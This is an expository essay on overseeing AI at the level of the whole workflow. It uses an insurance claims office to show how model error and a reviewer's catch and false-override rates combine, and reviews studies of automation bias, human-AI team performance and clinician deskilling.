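# Overseeing AI at the level of the workflow, and why the person using the tool is hard to monitor

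## The model, the user and the workflow as objects of oversight

Organisations oversee AI through tests, records and checks meant to ensure that their systems do acceptable work. Most of this effort goes into examining the AI itself, including its accuracy, whether that accuracy lasts, and its maker's documentation. In much ordinary use, though, a person handles the AI's output before it affects a patient, customer or court. That person accepts some outputs, rewrites others and may hardly read the rest. People who work on AI governance therefore disagree about whether an organisation should examine the AI alone or together with the people who use it.

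### A claims office

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims in a month. An AI system reads each file and drafts a decision to pay or refuse, with a letter giving reasons. A claims handler reads the draft, changes it if she thinks it is wrong, and signs it. The insurer sends the letter only after she has signed.

The *model* is the trained program that turns a claim file into a draft. The *tool* is the product built around the model, including the vendor's standing instructions to it, the documents it can look up and the screen with the "approve" button. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) takes two roles from the EU's AI Act. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. A *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. Here the vendor is the provider and the insurer is the deployer. Anyone who works with the tool is a *user*, and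 the handler is also a *reviewer* because her task is to check an output before it takes effect. The *workflow* is the whole sequence from the claim's arrival to the letter, including what the office does when a page is missing or a claimant appeals.

*Ground truth* is the correct decision on a claim, which someone can use to score the draft. Senior handlers can settle the correct decisions in advance for a test set of old claims, but for this month's claims nobody knows them until an appeal or audit reveals them, and most claims get neither. *Drift* is a change over time in the data or in the model's performance, as when a storm brings in a kind of claim that was rare in the training data.

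Suppose the model drafts 900 of the 1,000 decisions correctly. Its accuracy is 90%, but the number of wrong letters also depends on the handler. If she signs everything unread, 100 will be wrong. There will be fewer if she catches mistakes, and possibly more if she "corrects" drafts that were right. Under *model-centric oversight*, an organisation tests and monitors the model or product in isolation, so it looks at the 90%. Under *workflow-centric oversight*, it treats the AI and its users as one system and counts the wrong letters.

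### What testing the model does well

Model-centric oversight begins before release with validation, in which the provider runs the model on cases with known answers. For general-purpose language models, this usually means a benchmark, a published set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. The provider then writes documentation, often a model card, which is a short standard label giving the model's intended use and measured performance. Once the tool is running, engineers watch for drift and retrain the model when it gets worse. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, treats these steps as the model lifecycle, and banks follow a similar process under their supervisors' guidance on model risk.

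Validating the model itself has several advantages. If forty insurers license the same tool, one good validation serves them all. Studying each insurer's claims department separately would cost far more, and the results would differ for reasons that are hard to trace. Buyers can also compare two models that were tested the same way. And because the provider controls the model, a contract or a regulator can hold the provider to a numerical standard, whereas no provider can sensibly promise how another company's staff will behave.

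Deployers may also be unable to do the testing. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, October 2025), the report of a summit convened by the medical journal JAMA, quotes Robert Califf, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, as saying he did not believe that a single US health system was capable of validating an AI algorithm in clinical care. If hospitals cannot test the model alone, they also lack the capacity for the larger task of testing the model and the staff together.

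Still, testing has limits even as a way to check the model itself. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, calls evaluation before release common and valuable, but points out that it mostly happens in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same input can also produce different outputs on different runs. After release, ground truth is often late, expensive or missing. An engineer at the insurer may notice that the share of drafted refusals has risen from 20% to 30% and have no way of telling whether the extra refusals are mistakes.

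### The argument for a wider unit

What counts as the intervention is less obvious for an AI tool than for a drug. Angus and colleagues define it as the software plus its "delivery package", meaning the interface and the training that comes with it. The task and the setting are the context. An alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may help in an emergency department and do little on a ward, or work differently in a teaching hospital and a community one. By this definition, the insurer changes the intervention when it replaces a blank decision field with a pre-selected "refuse", even though the model stays the same.

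They also found that the monitoring standards proposed for health care AI cover safety, such as spotting invented content, and compliance with set procedures, but not effectiveness, meaning whether patients do better. They see a tacit assumption that testing before the sale has settled that question or that nobody needs to ask it. An insurer could meet the equivalent standards in full, with a signature on every file and no security incident all year, without ever counting its wrong letters. However, capturing health outcomes can cost more than developing the tool did, according to the summit report.

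A more formal version of the argument comes from Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding around it (instructions, memory, document search, interface, tools) and C is the context, including who the users are and how anyone oversees them. Take two clinical tools built on one model. The first passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and shows the reply. The second makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The weights are identical and the behaviour is not, so a test of M alone cannot distinguish the two tools. It could do so only if S and C were fixed or made no difference.

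To see whether S makes a difference, they ran three models under four different sets of instructions and collected 180 transcripts. Two coders, who did not know which instructions had produced each transcript, scored from 0 to 2 how much each answer would help a user check it. Instructions that asked for stated assumptions, uncertainty and ways to verify the answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o's score stayed at 0.33 under every set of instructions. A deployer therefore cannot assume that a safeguard that works with one model will work with another. No users took part, so the experiment covers the step from model to tool but not the handler.

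Some evidence about the user comes from medicine. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) compares the clinician alone, the clinician with AI, and the model alone on the same cases. Each gives a probability p that the patient has the condition, and the score is 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. An estimate of 80% scores 0.96 if the patient has the condition and 0.36 if not. The comparison covers 8,723 readings in six clinical settings. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone and worse than the model alone.

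The model's own score overstated what patients would get from the model and a clinician working together, as advocates of workflow-level oversight would expect. A defender of model testing can answer that the model alone performed best in every setting and that the people lowered the result. But that ranking does not always hold. The same paper cites a coding benchmark on which the AI agent alone passed 0.67% of tasks, people alone 18.89%, and the two together 31.11%. Someone who had tested only the agent would have rejected a useful tool. The coding figures are aggregates, without the case-by-case matching of the medical ones, so they are weaker evidence. Even so, a model's solo score can overstate or understate what the workflow will produce.

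### What the benchmarks leave out

Vishwarupe and colleagues audited sixteen public benchmarks to see whether they had begun to include workflows. Two trained coders from outside the author team read each benchmark's paper and documentation and scored what it measures on eight dimensions, with 0 for absent, 1 for partial or incidental, and 2 for substantive and explicitly measured. They had to support every score above zero with evidence from the source. The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores, including all sixteen for "workflow / oversight realism", the dimension most relevant here.

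| Score | What the score means on workflow and oversight | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Isolated outputs, with no workflow, policy or oversight | TruthfulQA, IFEval, MT-Bench, JudgeBench, BIG-Bench Hard |
| 1 | Some workflow or tool use, but no real test of responsibility, review or policy | Chatbot Arena, Arena-Hard, WildBench, Rifts, CURATe, Common Ground, HELM, RewardBench, MMLU-Pro, SafetyBench |
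| 2 | Policy limits, review structure, authority or accountability help to decide what counts as success | τ-bench |

Only one of the sixteen benchmarks, τ-bench, met the standard, and its score of 2 is generous. It tests an agent that has to serve a simulated customer while obeying a company's rules, and the coders based the score on those rules, not on whether a person checks the agent's work. Several other benchmarks scored 1 for little more than using prompts from real users. All sixteen scored 0 on a separate dimension, whether the benchmark measures how well an output helps its user verify it.

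One objection to the scoring scheme is that it comes from research on human-computer interaction and faults benchmarks for omitting things they never set out to measure. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that the scheme is not neutral. The audit also covers only benchmarks for language models and their judges, so it has no bearing on what a hospital finds when it validates a scanner on its own patients. The narrower finding that remains is still a problem for buyers, because the public scores people use to compare language models contain almost no information about review.

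They answer the objection that only model-level tests scale and allow comparison by arguing that current practice puts comparability ahead of validity. They propose testing models inside a small, fixed set of scaffolds and reporting the exact configuration. This would restore much of the comparability for tools. It would help less with people, because a laboratory can't hold a claims department constant the way it can a set of instructions.

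Governance documents have a similar gap. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) finds that existing frameworks call for human oversight but give less guidance on evaluating the resulting workflow, and that sign-off rules assume reviewers keep the ability to apply them. *HAIF* lists questions the model lifecycle leaves open, such as who reviews an output, to what standard, and who is responsible for it once it becomes part of a client's deliverable. An organisation can also change how it uses a tool without updating the tool's records. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes a model that an organisation adopts to summarise documents and later uses to rank or screen them, while its approval and risk register entry remain unchanged. Drift monitoring would miss this because the model may still perform as well as before.

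### Where the person stands

"Human oversight" can mean several different jobs. The usual terms place a person in, on or over a loop. The EU expert group's Ethics Guidelines, which In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* summarises, called the most distant position "in command". Baum and Laux find these spatial terms unhelpful and look at cause and effect instead. In practice, applying their test means asking what happens if the person does nothing.

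In the claims office as described, no letter goes out until the handler signs it, so she is a "gate", a person in the loop. If the insurer changes the rule so that letters go out at five o'clock unless a handler stops them, she becomes a "switch", a person on the loop who supervises and steps in. She may still sit at the same desk and read the same drafts. An older scale of automation puts these two arrangements on neighbouring levels, which hides how much has changed. If she is ill, the first office sends no letters and the second sends all of them. In a third version, a manager reads a monthly summary of refusals and appeals and can have the tool adjusted for next month, but this month's letters have already gone. Someone who checks the day's batch overnight, before release, can still stop a wrong letter, so delay alone does not separate the manager from the handler.

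Approving every output means reading all 1,000 drafts. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), reviewing aggregate results scales easily but reveals harm to individuals late. Organisations can combine these approaches within one workflow. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of written routines for coding agents that work unattended and found that 36% included a human approval step. These steps were concentrated on actions that were destructive, financial, external or in live systems.

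Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as a gate however routine it becomes, so a gate guarantees only a signature. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a decision is in effect automated when a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say but frequently followed the rating. Frequent agreement does not prove deference, since the ratings may often have been right. The two accounts are compatible because Baum and Laux describe the handler's power to stop a letter, while the EDPS is concerned with whether she exercises her own judgement.

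Someone also has to oversee the reviewer. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) separate a task layer from an oversight layer, using the example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans. The task layer contains the software and the radiologists who read its flags and decide on treatment. The oversight layer contains a senior radiologist who audits those decisions and a safety officer who watches for drift. They also count a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report as overseeing in real time, so the same person can belong to both layers. The claims handler belongs to both because her signature is a check on the model and also part of the work that a senior colleague has to check. That colleague needs the authority to change the staffing, the training or the screen as well as the model.

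## How the model's errors and the user's errors combine

The share of letters that go out wrong can be calculated from the model's mistakes and the claims handler's. The same simple calculation shows how an insurer can buy a more accurate model and then send more wrong letters.

### The final error rate

Let e be the share of drafts that the model gets wrong. The reviewer's *catch rate*, d, is the share of wrong drafts that she corrects. Her *false override rate*, f, is the share of correct drafts that she wrongly changes. A letter can be wrong because she missed a bad draft, which happens in e(1 − d) of all claims, or because she changed a good one, which happens in (1 − e)f of them. Adding the two gives

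final error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the model errs on 10% of the insurer's 1,000 claims, and the handler has a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 2%. The model gets 100 drafts wrong, of which the handler corrects 60 and misses 40. She also wrongly changes 18 of the 900 correct drafts. The insurer therefore sends 58 wrong letters, or 5.8% of the total.

Now suppose the vendor supplies a better model that errs on only 5% of drafts, half the previous rate. The handler gets used to good drafts, checks them less carefully, and corrects just 10% of the mistakes. She misses 45 of the 50 wrong drafts and spoils 19 of the 950 correct ones, so 64 letters (6.4%) go out wrong, a higher rate than with the old model.

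| Model error (e) | Catch rate (d) | False override rate (f) | Wrong letters per 1,000 | Wrong letters with no reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 2% | 58 | 100 |
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 39 | 50 |
| 5% | 10% | 2% | 64 | 50 |
| 1% | 60% | 2% | 24 | 10 |

The second row shows the result if the handler had stayed as attentive as before. The new model would have kept its advantage until her catch rate fell from 60% to 22%.

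In the last two rows, the handler makes the results worse than the model alone. This happens whenever she spoils more drafts than she repairs, or when (1 − e)f is greater than ed. A handler who catches 60% of mistakes can spoil up to 6.7% of correct drafts without making the results worse if the model errs 10% of the time, but only 0.6% if it errs 1% of the time. The handler in the last row is no worse at her job than the one in the first, but she has far fewer mistakes to find and slightly more correct drafts to spoil.

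The formula assumes that changing a wrong draft makes it right and that changing a right draft makes it wrong. Both are true when the only options are to pay or refuse. But a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one, and that change should not count towards the catch rate. The formula also gives every error the same weight, although refusing a valid claim for a burnt-down house is worse than overpaying a garage by a few pounds.

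Using a single catch rate is also a simplification. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some wrong ratings that the researchers had planted. The experts disagreed with 29% of the planted ratings that were two points off, 55% of those that were four points off, and 44% of the planted ratings overall. They also disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. Reviewers with these overall rates who turned every disagreement into a correction would improve on the AI only if it was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time.

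Asking reviewers to be more suspicious does not necessarily help. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the reviewer's job as signal detection, an idea from the psychology of perception that Gaube and colleagues also apply to monitoring. Signal detection theory has separate measures for how well a person can tell a signal from noise and how readily she reports one. A warier handler reports errors more readily, so she corrects more wrong drafts but also wrongly overrides more right ones. To raise the catch rate without raising the false override rate, she has to get better at telling wrong drafts from right ones, for instance through training or a screen that shows the relevant page of the file.

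### Following wrong advice and missing what nobody flagged

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. In the formula, it appears as a low catch rate.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues provides the clearest measurement of how a model's errors lead to user errors. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product, making the first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and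 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers.

In the formula, the catch rate is the share of mammograms with wrong suggestions that readers still graded correctly, and the false override rate is the share with right suggestions that they graded wrongly. Both are about 20% for the inexperienced readers. With 12 wrong suggestions in 40, they would get roughly 38% of mammograms wrong, compared with 30% if they copied every suggestion. The very experienced readers would get about 29% wrong, hardly better than copying. Few clinics would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so the sizes of these error rates do not carry over to practice.

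Language models give fluent reasons along with their answers, which might make wrong advice more persuasive. A randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according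 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the bad advice did not reach everyone.

Showing users why the AI reached its answer may not protect them from its errors. *From model failure to system harm* summarises a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

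The second half of automation bias is failing to look for problems when nothing has signalled one. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people doing programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes defective with no visible sign. It recorded where participants looked, what they did and how confident they felt. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks, failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed the fault, or misread that evidence when they saw it. A claims handler could do the same by checking the name, date and policy number on every draft but never opening the clause that the model had misapplied.

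### Ignoring good advice

Users also reject correct output, and one common cause is a history of false alarms. *AI Monitoring*, a post from the health-care improvement institute IHI, describes a model that flags heart failure patients at high risk of returning to hospital. It ranked patients well enough to pass the usual accuracy threshold, yet most of the patients it flagged did not return. If a care team receives ten alerts in a week and only one or two of those patients return, the team soon learns to ignore the alerts. A widely used sepsis model may impose a similar burden. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent evaluation which found that the model missed many cases (low sensitivity) and could generate a large number of alerts.

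A team that ignores every alert has a catch rate of 100% and a false override rate of 100%, because it dismisses every false alarm and every true alert. If one or two alerts in ten are true, this team makes one or two errors, while a team that acted on all ten would make eight or nine. Ignoring the alerts therefore produces fewer errors, and it is a bad policy only because missing a patient who is about to deteriorate is much worse than making an unnecessary phone call.

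A randomised trial in kidney medicine found that users can also ignore good advice without any false alarms beforehand. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 clinicians worked through complex written cases and listed up to three possible diagnoses for each. One group worked without AI. The other recorded its diagnoses, saw GPT-5's suggestions and could then revise. The lists included the correct diagnosis in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

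The clinicians in this trial were rarely misled. Of 69 answers that were initially right, only one became wrong after the clinician saw a wrong suggestion. The loss came from the 178 cases in which the clinician was initially wrong and GPT-5 was right. Clinicians corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Those 93 are false overrides in the terms used here, because the final answer differed from GPT-5's correct one.

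Oddly, before seeing any advice, the AI group in the trial had the right diagnosis on its list only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the group working without AI. Perhaps people put less effort into a first answer when they know help is coming, though the trial did not test this.

Radiologists followed bad suggestions, while kidney doctors turned down good ones. This may be because the kidney doctors had committed to an answer first, which made them less willing to change their minds whether the AI was right or wrong. There is little evidence on whether the order matters, however. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, found no significant difference in accuracy between workflows where the AI gave its opinion first and those where the clinician did. Expertise may matter as well. Aversion to algorithms appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is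 strongest among experts, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Experts might therefore catch more of the AI's mistakes but also reject more of its good advice. Bentegeac and colleagues found no significant difference by experience, but their trial was too small to rule one out.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

The results of a single experiment depend heavily on the task and on how often the AI is wrong. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments, published from 2020 to 2023, in a meta-analysis. They compared the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

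*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), and that this held in 85% of the studies. But people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). This second comparison is strict because the stronger party is chosen after the results are known. It is also the one that matters to an organisation deciding what to do with a tool that may already outperform its staff.

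The average combines opposite results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was better (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Results also differed by task. MIT Sloan, where two of the three researchers work, describes losses on making decisions and gains on creating content. Only 10% of the papers looked at creation, so there is much less evidence for the gains. The claims office does both kinds of work when it decides whether to pay a claim and then writes the letter.

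Simple arithmetic suggests why the accuracy of a person working with a model so often falls between the accuracy of each alone. Suppose the handler alone would get 80% of claims right and the model 90%. If she always goes with her own judgement, the office is wrong on 20% of claims. If she always accepts the model's answer, it is wrong on 10%. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, it is wrong on 15%. To get below 10%, she has to side with the model mainly when it is right, which requires some sense of when that is.

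Many of the experiments gave people little chance to develop that sense. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most had overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants afterwards whether they had been right. The human–AI combination tended to do better in studies that gave this feedback. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants also got feedback and with losses when they did not. The studies differed in other ways too, so feedback may not be the cause, and an experiment is needed to test whether it is.

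### Results with language models

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis were classifiers or similar tools. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) built a self-updating version covering only generative AI. They had AI agents search for papers, screen them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and there was almost no overlap with the earlier set.

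Again, people with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from 54 of the 451 experiments, because the rest did not measure the AI by itself. An organisation that runs the usual pilot, comparing work with and without the tool, would not measure this either. Removing eight outlying experiments reduces the loss to −0.20. Results varied widely between experiments, so these averages cannot be used to predict what will happen in a particular office. The combination did better where people and AI worked on different subtasks, although those studies may have differed in other ways.

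The automated analysis may be a weak point. A second AI agent, built on a different company's model, rechecked 30 papers at each stage, and the researchers' own checks were equally small. The agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include a paper, and found no wrong averages or sample sizes.

In medicine, a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues on clinicians working with large language models found potential benefits that depended on the task and substantial uncertainty across outcomes, according to the summary in *From model failure to system harm*. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2025), which looked only at diagnosis, pooled 15 studies published up to June 2025, with 498 physicians in total, and found that the models improved accuracy only slightly (g = 0.20). That average compares doctors with and without the model, so it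 cannot show how much of the model's ability went unused.

Two trials that also tested the model alone suggest that a structured exchange recovers more of the model's ability than simply giving people access to it, although the trials used different cases. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Bentegeac and colleagues describe, doctors with access to a language model scored 2 percentage points higher than doctors without it, a statistically insignificant difference, while the model alone scored 16 points above both groups. Clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate* came much closer to the model's level. The clinician and the AI each made an independent assessment, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 82% or 85%, depending on who went first, compared with 75% with conventional resources and 90% for the AI alone. The gap between the clinicians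 who used the AI and the AI alone was not statistically significant.

The widest gap comes from an experiment, described in Nature Asia, in which 1,298 members of the UK public worked through medical scenarios, some with one of three language models and some with their usual resources, such as a search engine. The models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in less than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Participants often gave the model incomplete or wrong information, and the model sometimes gave misleading answers. The error formula does not cover mistakes in what the user tells the model. In the claims office, the file reaches the model without passing through the handler, so e comes from the model and its data, but when the user writes the question, her mistakes also contribute to e.

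Outside medicine, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that an AI assistant improved legal review. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who did not answer a lawsuit, and reviewers have to check that each case meets a list of requirements. With the assistant, they were 6.0% more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They wrongly accepted fewer requirements, and there was no evidence that they wrongly rejected more, so the improvement did not come simply from being more suspicious.

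People and AI together sometimes do better than either alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions in teams with more than one AI and could keep their own answer or switch. The people alone got just over a third right, and the best AI on each team, picked in hindsight for each question, got about three quarters right. The teams got 81.7% right. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI responses. Most of the benefit came from people who recognised they were wrong and switched to a correct AI answer. People switched from a correct answer to a wrong one less often.

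*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* gets a similar result just by statistically pooling diagnoses that physicians and language models had made separately. The physicians don't see the AI's answer before giving their own, so automation bias cannot arise. Pooling works when the physicians and models make different mistakes. It also needs several opinions on every case, which few claims offices would pay for.

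### Whether stronger models make these findings obsolete

One objection is that these experiments tested old models. The 2024 analysis gives this some support. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappeared when the researchers looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. If the gap was already closing, better models might have closed it.

The newer data count against the idea that the improvement in models up to GPT-5 solved the problem. *AutoAnalysis* found a loss of 0.35 for generative AI, and clinicians with GPT-5 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5 alone. However, the agents that compiled *AutoAnalysis* ran on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which are newer than any model in the trials described here, so the evidence cannot settle what happens with the models that people use now.

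There is also reason to expect the shortfall to persist, because as e falls, the handler has fewer mistakes to correct and more good drafts to spoil, so a fixed false override rate does more damage. This fits the 2024 result that human-AI pairs fell furthest below the AI alone when the AI was stronger than the person. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people also gained most over working alone in these cases. A stronger model can therefore help its users more even as their combined performance falls further below what the model would achieve alone.

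Users may also adjust badly to a stronger model. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, use a mathematical model of a worker with limited time who decides how much effort to put into each project and so how many projects to take on. If she judges the AI's ability correctly, a larger AI always raises her total output. If she overrates it, she cuts her effort too fast, and over some range a larger AI lowers the total. If she underrates it, output still rises, but more slowly. The paper does not observe real workers, and it counts successful projects instead of errors per project. Its premise that people misjudge the AI has some support. Qi and Wang cite a field experiment by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had saved them time when they had taken 19% longer.

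Users' errors can also be reduced without changing the model. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The trial shows that users of a newer model still miss errors that an on-screen warning could have helped them catch, but it does not show how often such a model makes errors, because the researchers planted them.

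The objection is partly right, since complacency does less harm when the model is better. A handler who signs everything unread has a catch rate of zero and a false override rate of zero, so her final error rate is the model's own, e. If the model errs on 1% of claims, she sends ten wrong letters in 1,000. At that error rate, a reviewer who spoils 2% of good drafts creates more wrong letters than she prevents, even if she catches every mistake, which raises the question of whether to keep her in the workflow.

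The answer depends on whether the model is that good on the insurer's own claims, and scores on written test cases are a poor guide to that. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a systematic review in which language models beat humans in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. The insurer also needs the handler's two rates. A good model makes the catch rate harder to measure, because at an error rate of 1% a month's claims contain only about ten wrong drafts, and nobody in the office knows which ones they are.

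## How users change as they work with AI

Suppose the insurer finds a way to measure the claims handler's catch rate and false override rate in the week it introduces the tool. The figures describe someone who was deciding every claim herself until the week before. A year later, she may have forgotten policy wording she no longer looks up, or stopped expecting the drafts to be wrong. The vendor may also have replaced the drafting tool with an agent that handles the whole claim. Any of these changes could affect her rates, but only the last would appear in a record of product updates.

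### Loss of skill

A handler who no longer decides claims from scratch gets less practice at it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, describes how each act of delegation may be reasonable and efficient while together they wear away the skill. Losing the skill affects oversight even if the software never fails, because a reviewer who can't work out the right answer has little to compare the draft with.

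The most discussed field evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-spotting software in late 2021. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The software switched on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the software arrived, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change.

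The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged over 27 years of experience.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so other changes that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload might have lowered detection. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months,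 and wondered whether they had changed their habits instead. The second group of patients also contained more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but was slightly younger, and younger patients tend to have fewer. Adjusting for age and sex hardly altered the result, though it can't correct for unrecorded differences.

With the software on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, more than they found unaided in that period but fewer than before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. In that case, a clinic that compared its days with and without the tool would see a gain even though it was finding fewer adenomas overall than it used to. But the figures also fit the possibility that the later patients had fewer adenomas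 to find, which would lower both rates. The number of advanced (higher-risk) adenomas found per colonoscopy stayed about the same, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after.

A Norwegian trial weakens the case further. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so the percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

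| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors barely changed. Their confidence interval is consistent with a modest decline (an odds ratio as low as 0.76) but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. Among the inexperienced doctors, the apparent gain from 31.9% to 36.3% disappeared when the analysis adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations. Their result is harder to interpret because they were gaining experience anyway over roughly two years, which could hide a loss, and because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

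Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and the Norwegian paper offers a way to reconcile them. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The decline may therefore fade once doctors stop using the software, which would make it closer to a habit than a lost skill. But the insurer's handler uses the tool every day, so the decline might persist. Pedersen and colleagues also cite some evidence against a decline during continued use. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, detection without the software held steady after its introduction, although the doctors could have improved for other reasons over that time.

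*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) calls the colonoscopy research inconsistent. A hospital has reason to check for lost skill but no reliable estimate of how much to expect or how soon.

Evidence of longer-term skill loss comes from automation that predates current AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Claims reviewers depend on much the same abilities.

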